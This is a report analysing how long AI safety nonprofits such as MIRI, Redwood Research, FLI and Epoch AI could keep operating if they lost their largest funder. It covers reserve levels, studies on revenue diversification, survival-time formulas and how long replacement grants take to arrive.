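| 4 or 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 16% |
| More than 6 | 20% |

Respondents were told to leave out cash in a separate reserve fund, which two-thirds of nonprofits in the survey had, so many had more money than the table suggests. But they were not told to subtract unpaid bills or donor-restricted money. Only 36 percent received at least half of their grants and donations without restrictions, so some of the reported cash was probably unavailable for salaries and rent.

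The sample is also uneven. 38 percent of the responses came from California and Georgia, and nearly half of the organizations spent less than $1 million a year. The survey also came at a difficult time. According to Nonprofit Finance Fund's summary of the results, *State of the Nonprofit Sector Survey*, 36 percent of respondents ended 2024 with a deficit, the highest share in ten years of survey data.

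MIRI's 17 months of reserves at the end of 2025 were well above these figures, but many of the surveyed nonprofits face a different risk. More than half receive state or local government money, which often arrives late. Of the 1,330 respondents who reported how quickly governments paid them, 45 percent usually received the money on time and 89 percent received it within 90 days of the due date. A three-month reserve would cover most of these delays. When payments were late, 37 percent of the affected nonprofits used savings or other existing resources, 36 percent borrowed from a financial institution, and 21 percent paused or reduced services.

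When a nonprofit loses its main funder, how long its reserve lasts depends on how much of its income that funder provided. A reserve of six months' spending would last two years if the organization lost a quarter of its income and changed nothing else, but only six months if it lost all of it. A target of three to six months therefore means little unless we also know what share of income comes from the largest funder.

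Replacing a grant may also have become harder. Among survey respondents with foundation funding, 30 percent thought the wait for grant decisions had grown since late 2022, while 9 percent thought it had shortened. Nearly half reported smaller grants on average, and 13 percent reported larger ones.

### Measures of financial vulnerability

In 1991 the economists Howard Tuckman and Cyril Chang proposed a way to identify nonprofits at financial risk. By their definition, as *Understanding Nonprofit Financial Health* describes it, a vulnerable nonprofit is one that is likely to cut its services after a financial shock. They looked for four signs:

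- **Low equity.** The organization has few net assets compared with its revenue, so it has little to sell or borrow against.
- **Concentrated revenue.** It has few other sources to turn to if one disappears.
- **Low administrative costs.** It has less it can cut before it has to cut services.
- **Low margins.** Its revenue barely exceeds its spending, so a small loss of income produces a deficit.

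Low administrative costs are a surprising warning sign, because many donors take them as evidence of good management. The reasoning is that an organization with a large office staff can dismiss some of them and keep its programs running, while a lean one has to start by cutting programs.

Later tests give little reason to use these signs to predict financial distress. *Assessing Financial Vulnerability in the Nonprofit Sector* (Keating and colleagues, 2005) compared Tuckman and Chang's model with two older models for predicting corporate bankruptcy, by Edward Altman and James Ohlson. Ohlson's model did better than the other two on four measures of vulnerability, but none of the three predicted financial distress effectively, even when the researchers combined them. The researchers then proposed their own model.

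These signs of financial vulnerability are especially unreliable for an organization that records large grants all at once. Redwood Research recorded almost no revenue in 2024, so its net assets were about 295 times its revenue and its deficit was about 131 times its revenue. The first ratio would make it look like one of the safest nonprofits in the country and the second like one of the most vulnerable, but neither is a useful guide to whether it could pay its staff.

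### Whether diversification helps

Some of the evidence for diversification comes from *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009), a study of almost 300,000 US nonprofits from 1991 to 2003. It found that revenue was steadier at nonprofits that relied more equally on earned income, investments and contributions, and less stable at those that relied mainly on donations. But size mattered more than diversification, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*. In that article, William Foster, a partner at the consultancy Bridgespan, interpreted the results as showing that the first 5 or 10 percent of income from another source helps most.

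A later study of 103,701 nonprofits did not find the same benefit. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, measured diversification in four ways, dividing income into 3, 4, 7 or 13 types. In the full sample, none of the four measures had a statistically significant link with how much revenue fluctuated.

Chikoto and her colleagues also looked separately at 25,175 nonprofits that had several kinds of donations and grants but few other kinds of income. This group is probably the closest to AI safety nonprofits. Only the calculation with three broad types of income gave a significant result, and it linked diversification to slightly less stable revenue. Adding a type of income can plausibly have this effect if the new type is unstable. They cite earlier research which found that investment income is by far the most volatile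 of the three types.

In a dissertation at the University of Georgia, Choi found that diversification made revenue steadier in normal times but helped less during economic downturns, when organizations most need it. Some sources of income held up better than others, so an organization's choice of sources may matter as much as their number. Having several funders would likewise help AI safety nonprofits less if those funders all lost money when technology shares fell.

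The strongest argument on the other side concerns growth. *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (Chikoto and Neely, 2014) found that nonprofits with more concentrated revenue grew faster between 1998 and 2003. The 2016 study, which used data from the same years, suggests that among nonprofits that relied on donations and grants, those with a single type of income would have grown about 16 percentage points more over five years than those with income spread evenly across 13 types.

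That comparison is between two extremes. For a more ordinary difference in diversification, the gap in growth would be about 4 percentage points over five years, a period in which the median nonprofit in the full sample grew by 25 percent. Concentration therefore seems to make a modest difference, and most of the variation in growth has other causes, since the model for the full sample explained only 3 percent of it.

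The study is much less useful for judging whether concentration is safe. The researchers included only nonprofits with five years of data and removed returns that marked an organization's closure. A charity that lost its only large source of income in 2000 and closed the next year would not appear in the results. If concentration helped the survivors grow but also caused more closures, the results would show only the growth.

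In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big*, Foster and Perreault (2007) identified 144 US nonprofits, excluding hospitals and colleges, that had been founded since 1970 and had reached $50 million in annual revenue by 2003. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90 percent had one dominant type of funding, which on average provided just over 90 percent of their money. But the study included only nonprofits that had become large, and an unknown number of others may have concentrated on one type of funding and failed.

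Growth can also cause concentration. Until the mid-1990s, the American Kidney Fund had less than $6 million in revenue, which came from a mix of sources. A change in federal law then led it to seek corporate donations to help patients pay for dialysis, and by 2004 its revenue was nearly $70 million. Its income became concentrated because one source grew much faster than the others, so a similar nonprofit could not expect to grow just by giving up its smaller donors.

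Bridgespan (2024) repeated its earlier work with newer organizations. It found 297 large nonprofits founded since 1990, and more than 90 percent of those it studied also had one dominant type of income. *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* (Kelley, Senbet and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of US nonprofits of any size get most of their revenue from a single type of income. Having one main type of income is so common that it can't explain much about why some nonprofits grow and others don't.

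A 2019 meta-analysis by ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager found that revenue diversification has only a small average effect on nonprofits' financial health. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, they describe the individual findings as "messy and conflicting". One reason is that researchers define financial health in different ways, including growth, stability and survival. Another is that the effect varies by type of nonprofit. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, a study of 11,335 organizations from 2003 to 2020, found that diversification made their finances worse.

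Hung and Hager's arguments may be more useful to a director than the average effect. A second source of income gives an organization money to fall back on and more freedom to disagree with its main funder. But each new source takes staff time and may cost more than it brings in at first. New funding can also discourage existing donors, who may decide the organization no longer needs them. A small donor who hears that an AI safety group has received tens of millions of dollars could easily reach that conclusion, and the group would then depend even more on its largest funder.

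### Several types of income or several donors

Most of these studies count types of income without counting the people or institutions that provide each type. A concentration index can be very different when it is calculated from individual providers instead of income types.

| Where the income comes from | Index by type of income | Index by funder |
|---|---|---|
| One foundation gives all of it | 1 | 1 |
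| Ten foundations give equal grants | 1 | 0.1 |
| One foundation gives half, and ten clients pay equal fees for the rest | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| One foundation gives half as a grant and pays half as fees | 0.5 | 1 |

If a researcher counts types of funding, the organization with ten foundations looks completely concentrated, even though it would lose only a tenth of its income if one foundation left. The same method makes the organization in the last row look diversified, but the loss of one funder would eliminate all its income.

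Most of the large nonprofits that Foster and Perreault interviewed relied on one type of funding but got it from several funders, like the nonprofit with ten foundations. Youth Villages, which helps children and families, got more than 90 percent of its money from state government contracts, but those contracts were with several departments in several states. The findings therefore don't support relying on a single donor. Foster and Perreault also wrote that nonprofits that concentrate on one type of funding still need to manage risk.

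Population Services International, a global health charity, started with one main funder and later added others. When it had about $4 million in annual revenue, more than 90 percent came from the US Agency for International Development. When its revenue passed $200 million, it still relied mostly on government agencies, but its funders included Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and the United Nations.

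Shelterforce (2012) reported that several of the fastest-growing organizations in a Bridgespan study of about 200 large nonprofits founded since 1975 had received a large early gift from one source. The early dependence of groups such as Epoch AI and Resolution on Coefficient Giving therefore has precedents among organizations that did well, although the study covered only successful organizations.

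Most AI safety nonprofits with usable figures have neither several types of income nor several large donors. Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute, for example, each get most of their money from one funder. Lightcone Infrastructure is a partial exception because it earns millions from its venue. For the others, finding more donors of the same type would be a smaller change than adding new types of income, since they already know how to apply for grants. But an AI safety group that wants to replace a $20 million annual grant has very few other funders to ask, whereas Population Services International could turn to other governments with large aid budgets.

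Foundations have also rarely been the main funders of large nonprofits. Foster and Perreault found only two organizations in their study, or 2 percent, that were funded mainly by foundations, and one of them was the Stowers Institute for Medical Research. Nonprofit Quarterly's *In Search of Sustainable Funding* (2007) found that foundation grants made up a smaller share of funding at larger organizations. This may be changing, because Bridgespan found in 2024 that a growing share of very large nonprofits rely mainly on philanthropy.

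### Two research institutes with long-term backing

The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California and the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts are better comparisons than a typical charity, because both employ researchers and have operated for decades. The Monterey Bay institute studies the ocean and depends heavily on the Packard Foundation. Whitehead does biomedical research and has several large sources of income. The figures below come from the Monterey Bay institute's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* and Whitehead's *Financial Summary*.

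| 2025 | Monterey Bay | Whitehead |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $88.2 million | $128.4 million |
| Spending | $91.0 million | $114.7 million |
| Largest source of income | Packard Foundation, 67% | Intellectual property, 41% |
| Federal grants | $24.1 million | $13.3 million |
| Share of spending that its other income would cover | 32% | 66% |

The Monterey Bay institute has a small reserve for an organization with $230 million in net assets. At the end of 2025 it held $26.9 million in cash and corporate bonds. Subtracting $13.4 million in short-term debts and $4.9 million in donor-restricted money leaves $8.7 million, enough for about five weeks of spending. Much of its wealth is in ships, underwater vehicles and buildings, which it could not sell quickly without giving up its research. The board has set aside $18.7 million as an operating reserve but requires only $6 million, less than one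 month of spending.

The institute can operate this way because its funder commits money early. In June 2025 the Packard Foundation promised $58.8 million for the institute's work in 2026. If the foundation keeps to that schedule and decides one June not to renew, the institute will have about six months to find other money or make cuts before its funding ends. An AI safety nonprofit with a three-year grant has more security at the start, but less at the end if its funder doesn't decide whether to renew until the final month.

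The foundation is also unlikely to leave without warning. Since 1994 it has been the institute's only member, which gives it the power to elect the board, and some of its trustees and officers are also directors or officers of the institute. The closest parallel in AI safety is the Future of Life Institute, whose president leads the foundation that funds it. This arrangement reduces independence, because an organization would find it hard to criticize a funder that chose its board, or to do work that funder disliked.

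Whitehead has much more protection against the loss of one donor. Its corporate and foundation support totaled $21.7 million in 2025. Without any of that money, its $13.7 million surplus would have become a deficit of $8.0 million, or 7 percent of its spending. Intellectual property income, its largest source of revenue, rose from $37.7 million in 2024 to $53.1 million in 2025 and accounted for nearly all of Whitehead's revenue growth. If much of that income comes from a few patents, it could fall sharply when they expire.

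Few AI safety nonprofits could copy this model soon. A group that publishes its research freely has little to license, and investment income on Whitehead's scale requires very large savings. Whitehead's investments provided 22 percent of its revenue, enough to pay for about a quarter of its spending. An organization that withdrew 4 percent of its investments each year would need more than six years of spending in savings to cover the same share, whereas MIRI's target is two years.

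### Young organizations that grow quickly

Much of this evidence comes from older organizations. In Nonprofit Finance Fund's survey, 41 percent of respondents had started before 1990 and only 8 percent since 2020. Chikoto-Schultz and Neely (2016), in *Exploring the Nexus of Nonprofit Financial Stability and Financial Growth*, found that nonprofits with both steady and growing revenue tended to be older. Age may help an organization build savings and donor relationships, but weaker organizations have also had more time to close and drop out of the data. Epoch AI and BlueDot Impact began in 2022, so until very recently neither would have had the five years of data required for the 2016 diversification study.

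The research on steady revenue also has a problem when applied to organizations with multi-year grants. Chikoto and colleagues, following Carroll and Stater, measured how far each nonprofit's recorded revenue differed from its expected level. An unconditional multi-year grant makes recorded revenue jump in the first year and then fall, even if the cash arrives evenly. By contrast, suppose an organization gets $2 million of its $3 million yearly income from a funder that decides each December whether to continue. Its revenue is perfectly stable by this measure, even though it could lose two-thirds of its income at the end of any year.

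## How long organizations would last without their largest funder

Survival time is the number of months an organization could continue after losing a given funder. The simplest estimate assumes that the organization's income used to equal its spending, that it cuts nothing, and that its other donors keep giving at the same rate:

survival time = months of spending in reserve ÷ share of income lost

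An organization with six months of reserves that loses 60 percent of its income would last 10 months, because its other income still pays 40 percent of the bills. With three months of reserves and a 90 percent loss, it would last 3.3 months.

| Reserve | 30% of income lost | 60% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 12 months | 40 | 20 | 13.3 |
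| 24 months | 80 | 40 | 26.7 |

Doubling the reserve extends how long an organization would last without its largest funder by as much as halving that funder's share, but the costs are different. An organization that spends $6 million a year would have to save $3 million once to go from six months of reserves to 12. To cut its largest funder's share from 60 to 30 percent, it would have to raise $1.8 million from other donors every year.

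The months run from the date the funder's money stops, so a funder that keeps paying during a four-month notice period adds four months. The estimate is too high for an organization that was already running a deficit. If income covered only 80 percent of spending before the loss, six months of reserves would last a little under nine months after a 60 percent drop in income, instead of 10.

### Unpaid grants and closing costs

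A fuller formula drops the assumption that income equalled spending. It also includes promised money and the cost of shutting down:

survival time = (reserve + committed but unpaid grants − closing costs) ÷ (monthly spending − remaining monthly income)

Closing costs include notice pay, pay for unused holiday, the remaining lease payments and a final set of accounts. The formula subtracts them because an organization that spends this money on its normal work can't pay its staff and creditors when it closes.

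Suppose an organization has a reserve of $3 million, and funders still owe it $1.5 million. Closing would cost $600,000, which leaves $3.9 million for operations. The organization spends $500,000 a month and, after losing its largest funder, still receives $200,000 a month, so it would use the $3.9 million to cover a shortfall of $300,000 a month.

| What happens | Calculation | Months |
|---|---|---|
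| Only the largest funder leaves | $3.9 million ÷ $300,000 | 13 |
| The other donors also halve their giving | $3.9 million ÷ $400,000 | 9.75 |
| The organization cuts spending by 40% after month 3 | 3 months, then $3.0 million ÷ $100,000 | 33 |
| Both | 3 months, then $2.7 million ÷ $200,000 | 16.5 |

The second row could easily happen if the donors' wealth depends on the same share prices.

The 40 percent cut helps so much because it reduces the monthly shortfall by two-thirds. For the same reason, if the other donors keep giving, each month of delay shortens the organization's survival by two months, so cutting after month 6 would give it 27 months instead of 33.

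These figures leave out the cost of making the cut. If notice pay came to $300,000, the 33 months would fall to 30. A cut this large would almost certainly mean dismissals. Staff made up 73 percent of the budget in Apart Research's 2025 appeal, according to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. At that share, the organization in the example would spend $135,000 a month on everything else. Even if it eliminated all of that, it would still have to cut its payroll by 18 percent to save $200,000 a month.

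If the departing funder owed the $1.5 million in unpaid grants and refused to pay, the organization would last only eight months. If the money came after month 8, the organization would already have started spending what it needed to close. A grant from another donor can count as an unpaid grant or as remaining income, but not both.

### Which inputs matter most

Spending has the largest effect in this example. The table changes one input at a time by 20 percent, starting from 13 months.

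| Input | Months if 20% worse | Months if 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| Remaining monthly income | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| Reserve | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Unpaid grants | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Closing costs | 12.6 | 13.4 |

A 20 percent rise in spending adds $100,000 a month, which is a third of the shortfall. An outsider's estimate of spending may also be off by far more than 20 percent. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), for example, spent more than twice as much in 2025 as in 2024.

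Remaining income matters more when the largest funder's share is small. If the organization in the example still received $400,000 a month, it would last 39 months. If that income fell by 20 percent, it would last only 22 months. An organization that gets nearly everything from one funder has little other income to lose, so how long it lasts depends almost entirely on its reserve and rate of spending.

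### Estimates for MIRI and Redwood

The estimates below for real organizations set aside three months of staff pay and benefits to cover closing costs. The three-month figure is an assumption, since none of the four organizations publishes its closing costs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would last between 29 and 47 months from January 2026, until some time between June 2028 and late 2029, if it received no more large gifts. The estimate starts from the $25.3 million that MIRI had after its 2025 fundraiser and two large gifts in early 2026, and subtracts $1.1 million for shutting down. The low figure assumes spending of $10 million a year and no income. The high figure assumes spending of $8 million a year and $1.8 million a year from small donors, the amount they gave in the fundraiser.

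The high figure may overstate how much small donors would give. MIRI reported that 155 returning donors provided 62 percent of the direct donations and 195 new donors provided the rest. If only the returning donors gave again, MIRI would receive about $1.1 million a year and last 42 months.

The simple formula would be badly wrong for MIRI. Dividing its 38 months of reserves by Dustin Moskovitz's 61 percent share of the new money gives 62 months, but this assumes that the other $6.3 million would arrive every year. Most of it was a single anonymous gift and a matching grant. MIRI has also already received Moskovitz's $10 million and would keep it if he never gave again.

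Redwood Research would have lasted 24 to 31 months without any new income after the end of 2024, which is until between the end of 2026 and the summer of 2027. The 24-month estimate uses its full 2024 spending from ProPublica, and the 31-month estimate excludes its transfer to Constellation. The share of its income that comes from its largest funder is unknown, but it doesn't affect these estimates because they assume all income stops.

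That estimate describes a much smaller organization than Redwood is now. Redwood's current reserve and budget are unknown, so we can't calculate how long it would last today. Its risk depends partly on how much it saves from its two-year grant of more than $70 million. If it had no other money and spent $70 million evenly over the two years, it would have no reserves when the grant ended. If it saved $14 million of that instead, it could spend $28 million a year and end with six months of reserves.

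### Estimates for the Future of Life Institute and Epoch

With only its own money, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would have had to start closing almost immediately if the Lightcone Foundation had stopped funding it at the end of 2025. FLI had about $1.5 million after short-term debts. Three months of pay would have used $1.25 million of that, according to its accounts. The remaining $240,000 would have covered two days of spending at the 2025 rate, or about two weeks if FLI had stopped all its grants, campaigns, travel and outside contracts and paid only for its staff and office.

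FLI could also have tried to collect the $1.1 million that related organizations owed it. But the Future of Life Foundation, the charity that the Lightcone Foundation exists to support, owed most of this and might have been short of money at the same time.

If the Lightcone Foundation instead kept funding FLI and neither received any new gifts, the foundation's money would last the 15 to 34 months estimated earlier, assuming all of it went to FLI. It would last 35 to 80 months if FLI also made no grants to other charities.

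The foundation could probably pay quickly. Its 2022 tax return, republished by Siviq, shows only $100 in cash, but $129.5 million in publicly traded securities and $18.1 million in hedge funds and private holdings. The foundation classes all of its net assets as donor-restricted, so FLI cannot treat the money as its own. The foundation's board decides how to spend it within those restrictions.

Epoch AI publishes neither its reserves nor its budget, so how long it would last can't be calculated. If its income equals its spending and Coefficient Giving provides an estimated 80 to 96 percent of that income, reserves equal to one month of spending would last 1.04 to 1.25 months after Coefficient Giving left, if its other funders kept giving.

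If the $22.7 million Epoch AI lists for October 2026 is meant to last a year, Epoch would have money until about October 2027 even if Coefficient Giving paid nothing more. If Coefficient Giving paid the remaining $45 million or so of its three-year grant before leaving, the money would last until about October 2029. Any reserve would extend these dates.

Epoch's growth could quickly make a reserve figure outdated. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that Epoch was roughly tripling its capacity. If its spending also tripled, a reserve that used to cover six months would cover two.

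| | Counted from | Assumptions | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | January 2026 | No more large gifts | 29 to 47 |
| Redwood at its 2024 size | End of 2024 | No income | 24 to 31 |
| Redwood at its present size | | Reserve and budget unknown | Unknown |
| FLI alone | End of 2025 | The Lightcone Foundation stops paying | Half a month at most |
| FLI with the Lightcone Foundation | End of 2025 | All the foundation's money goes to FLI, no new gifts | 15 to 80 |
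| Epoch AI | | Reserve and budget unknown | Unknown |

### Why useful work ends before the money does

An organization with 13 months of money can't work normally for that whole time. For example, it can't safely begin an 18-month project. MIRI wants two years of reserves partly so that it can start long projects.

If staff start leaving for more secure jobs, those with the most offers may go first, and they may also be the people a new funder would most want to support. Their departure saves money, so the calculated survival time gets longer while the organization becomes less able to do its work.

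US accounting rules can require a nonprofit to disclose the problem well before its money runs out. Its managers must consider whether there is substantial doubt that it can continue for a year after it issues its accounts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's auditors signed its 2025 accounts in July 2026, so the assessment had to run to July 2027. The audited reserve alone would have lasted only until about the end of May 2027. The gifts of early 2026 presumably covered the remaining months, and the auditors raised no doubt. An organization without such gifts might have to disclose the doubt to its donors and staff while it still had almost a year of money.

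FLI's auditors raised no doubt either, despite its tiny reserve. They presumably expected the Lightcone Foundation to keep paying.

Leases usually matter less than staff costs, unless an organization closes soon after signing one. At the end of 2025, MIRI's lease required payments of $488,471 in 2026 and $247,844 in 2027. If MIRI had closed then, it would still have owed $736,000 in rent, nearly five weeks of spending. But the payments end around the middle of 2027, before MIRI would run out of money, so the estimate above includes no rent in its closing costs. FLI owed only $16,733 on its lease. An organization that owns an expensive building, as Lightcone Infrastructure does, could have a much harder time.

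Directors therefore have to decide to close while the organization still has money. If closing takes three months, the organization in the example would have to give notice before spending any of the $600,000 it set aside. If the directors spent that money on one more grant application and it was rejected, the staff might go without notice pay.

### How long it takes to replace a funder

Replacement grants that can be secured quickly are usually small. The table shows the decision times listed in Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 and how long one grant would cover the $300,000 monthly shortfall in the example.

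| Source | Time to a decision | Size of one grant | Shortfall covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Can be days | Up to $500,000 | Up to 51 days |
| BlueDot Impact seed grants | About 4 weeks | Up to $200,000 | Up to 20 days |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer | Usually up to $150,000 | Up to 15 days |
| Lightcone Commons | About 2 months planned for the first round | Unpublished | Unknown |
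| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), main round | Just over 5 months in 2026 | About $550,000 on average | 56 days |

Some of these sources would not help an established organization. BlueDot's seed grants are for new projects and organizations. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which aims to give a first response within 21 days, supports individuals and early-stage groups. Several of the larger funders, including Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation, take no general applications, so an organization seeking their support has no decision time to plan around. Coefficient Giving has a three-month target for its open calls, but this would not help an organization that had lost Coefficient Giving's funding.

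An organization that loses its funder can wait longer for the next application deadline than for the decision that follows. SFF closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. If it keeps the same calendar every year, an organization that loses its funder just before the deadline will wait a little over five months for an answer, and one that loses its funder just after will wait about 17 months. SFF also makes faster "Speculation Grants" outside the main round. About 40 people can approve these grants, and each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. One person's entire budget would cover the shortfall in the example for less than two months.

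Funders' stated dates are sometimes wrong. Lightcone Commons expected recommendations for its first round around 23 October 2026, but had published no results by 1 November. Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, said that day that it had been awarded $275,000, so applicants may have heard privately. In September, the chief executive of the company that runs SFF's grant process acknowledged that problems in the 2026 round had delayed decisions. SFF's recommendations then fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after the announcement.

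A public appeal can be faster, but only for moderate amounts. The $1.8 million that MIRI raised directly in December 2025 would cover the example's shortfall for six months. But MIRI is unusually well known, and it had expected to spend a lot of time fundraising in 2026 until the two large gifts arrived. Apart Research tried to raise about a year's budget in 21 days. It planned to shrink if it raised less, and half a million dollars would have lasted about six months.

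More money in the field may not do much to shorten the wait for replacement funding. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that most of the money new donors hope to give is held up because they rely on a tiny number of advisers to find and check grants. Coefficient Giving wrote this to recruit grantmakers, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. But if the argument is right, an organization could fail while donors who would have supported it were still waiting for advice.

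Solving the formula for the reserve shows how much an organization needs to get through a wait of a given length. The table assumes that income equaled spending before the organization lost its largest funder, that the organization makes no cuts, and that closing would cost 1.2 months of spending, as in the example.

| Time until replacement money arrives | 30% of income lost | 60% lost | 90% lost |
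|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.0 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 12 months | 4.8 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| 18 months | 6.6 | 12.0 | 17.4 |

A three-month reserve is just enough for a six-month wait for new funding if the organization loses 30 percent of its income. If it loses 60 percent, it can continue for only three months before it has to start closing. It would then have to decide whether to close before SFF answered, even if it had applied on the day its funder left. A six-month reserve would cover a six-month wait after a 60 percent loss, but not a 12-month wait. Lightcone Infrastructure took about eight months to raise enough to cover its first year without Good Ventures.

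Larger organizations would have to save a great deal to reach these levels. If Epoch spends $22.7 million a year from Coefficient Giving, and that money is 80 to 96 percent of its budget, it would need a reserve of about $25 million to get through a 12-month wait for a replacement funder.
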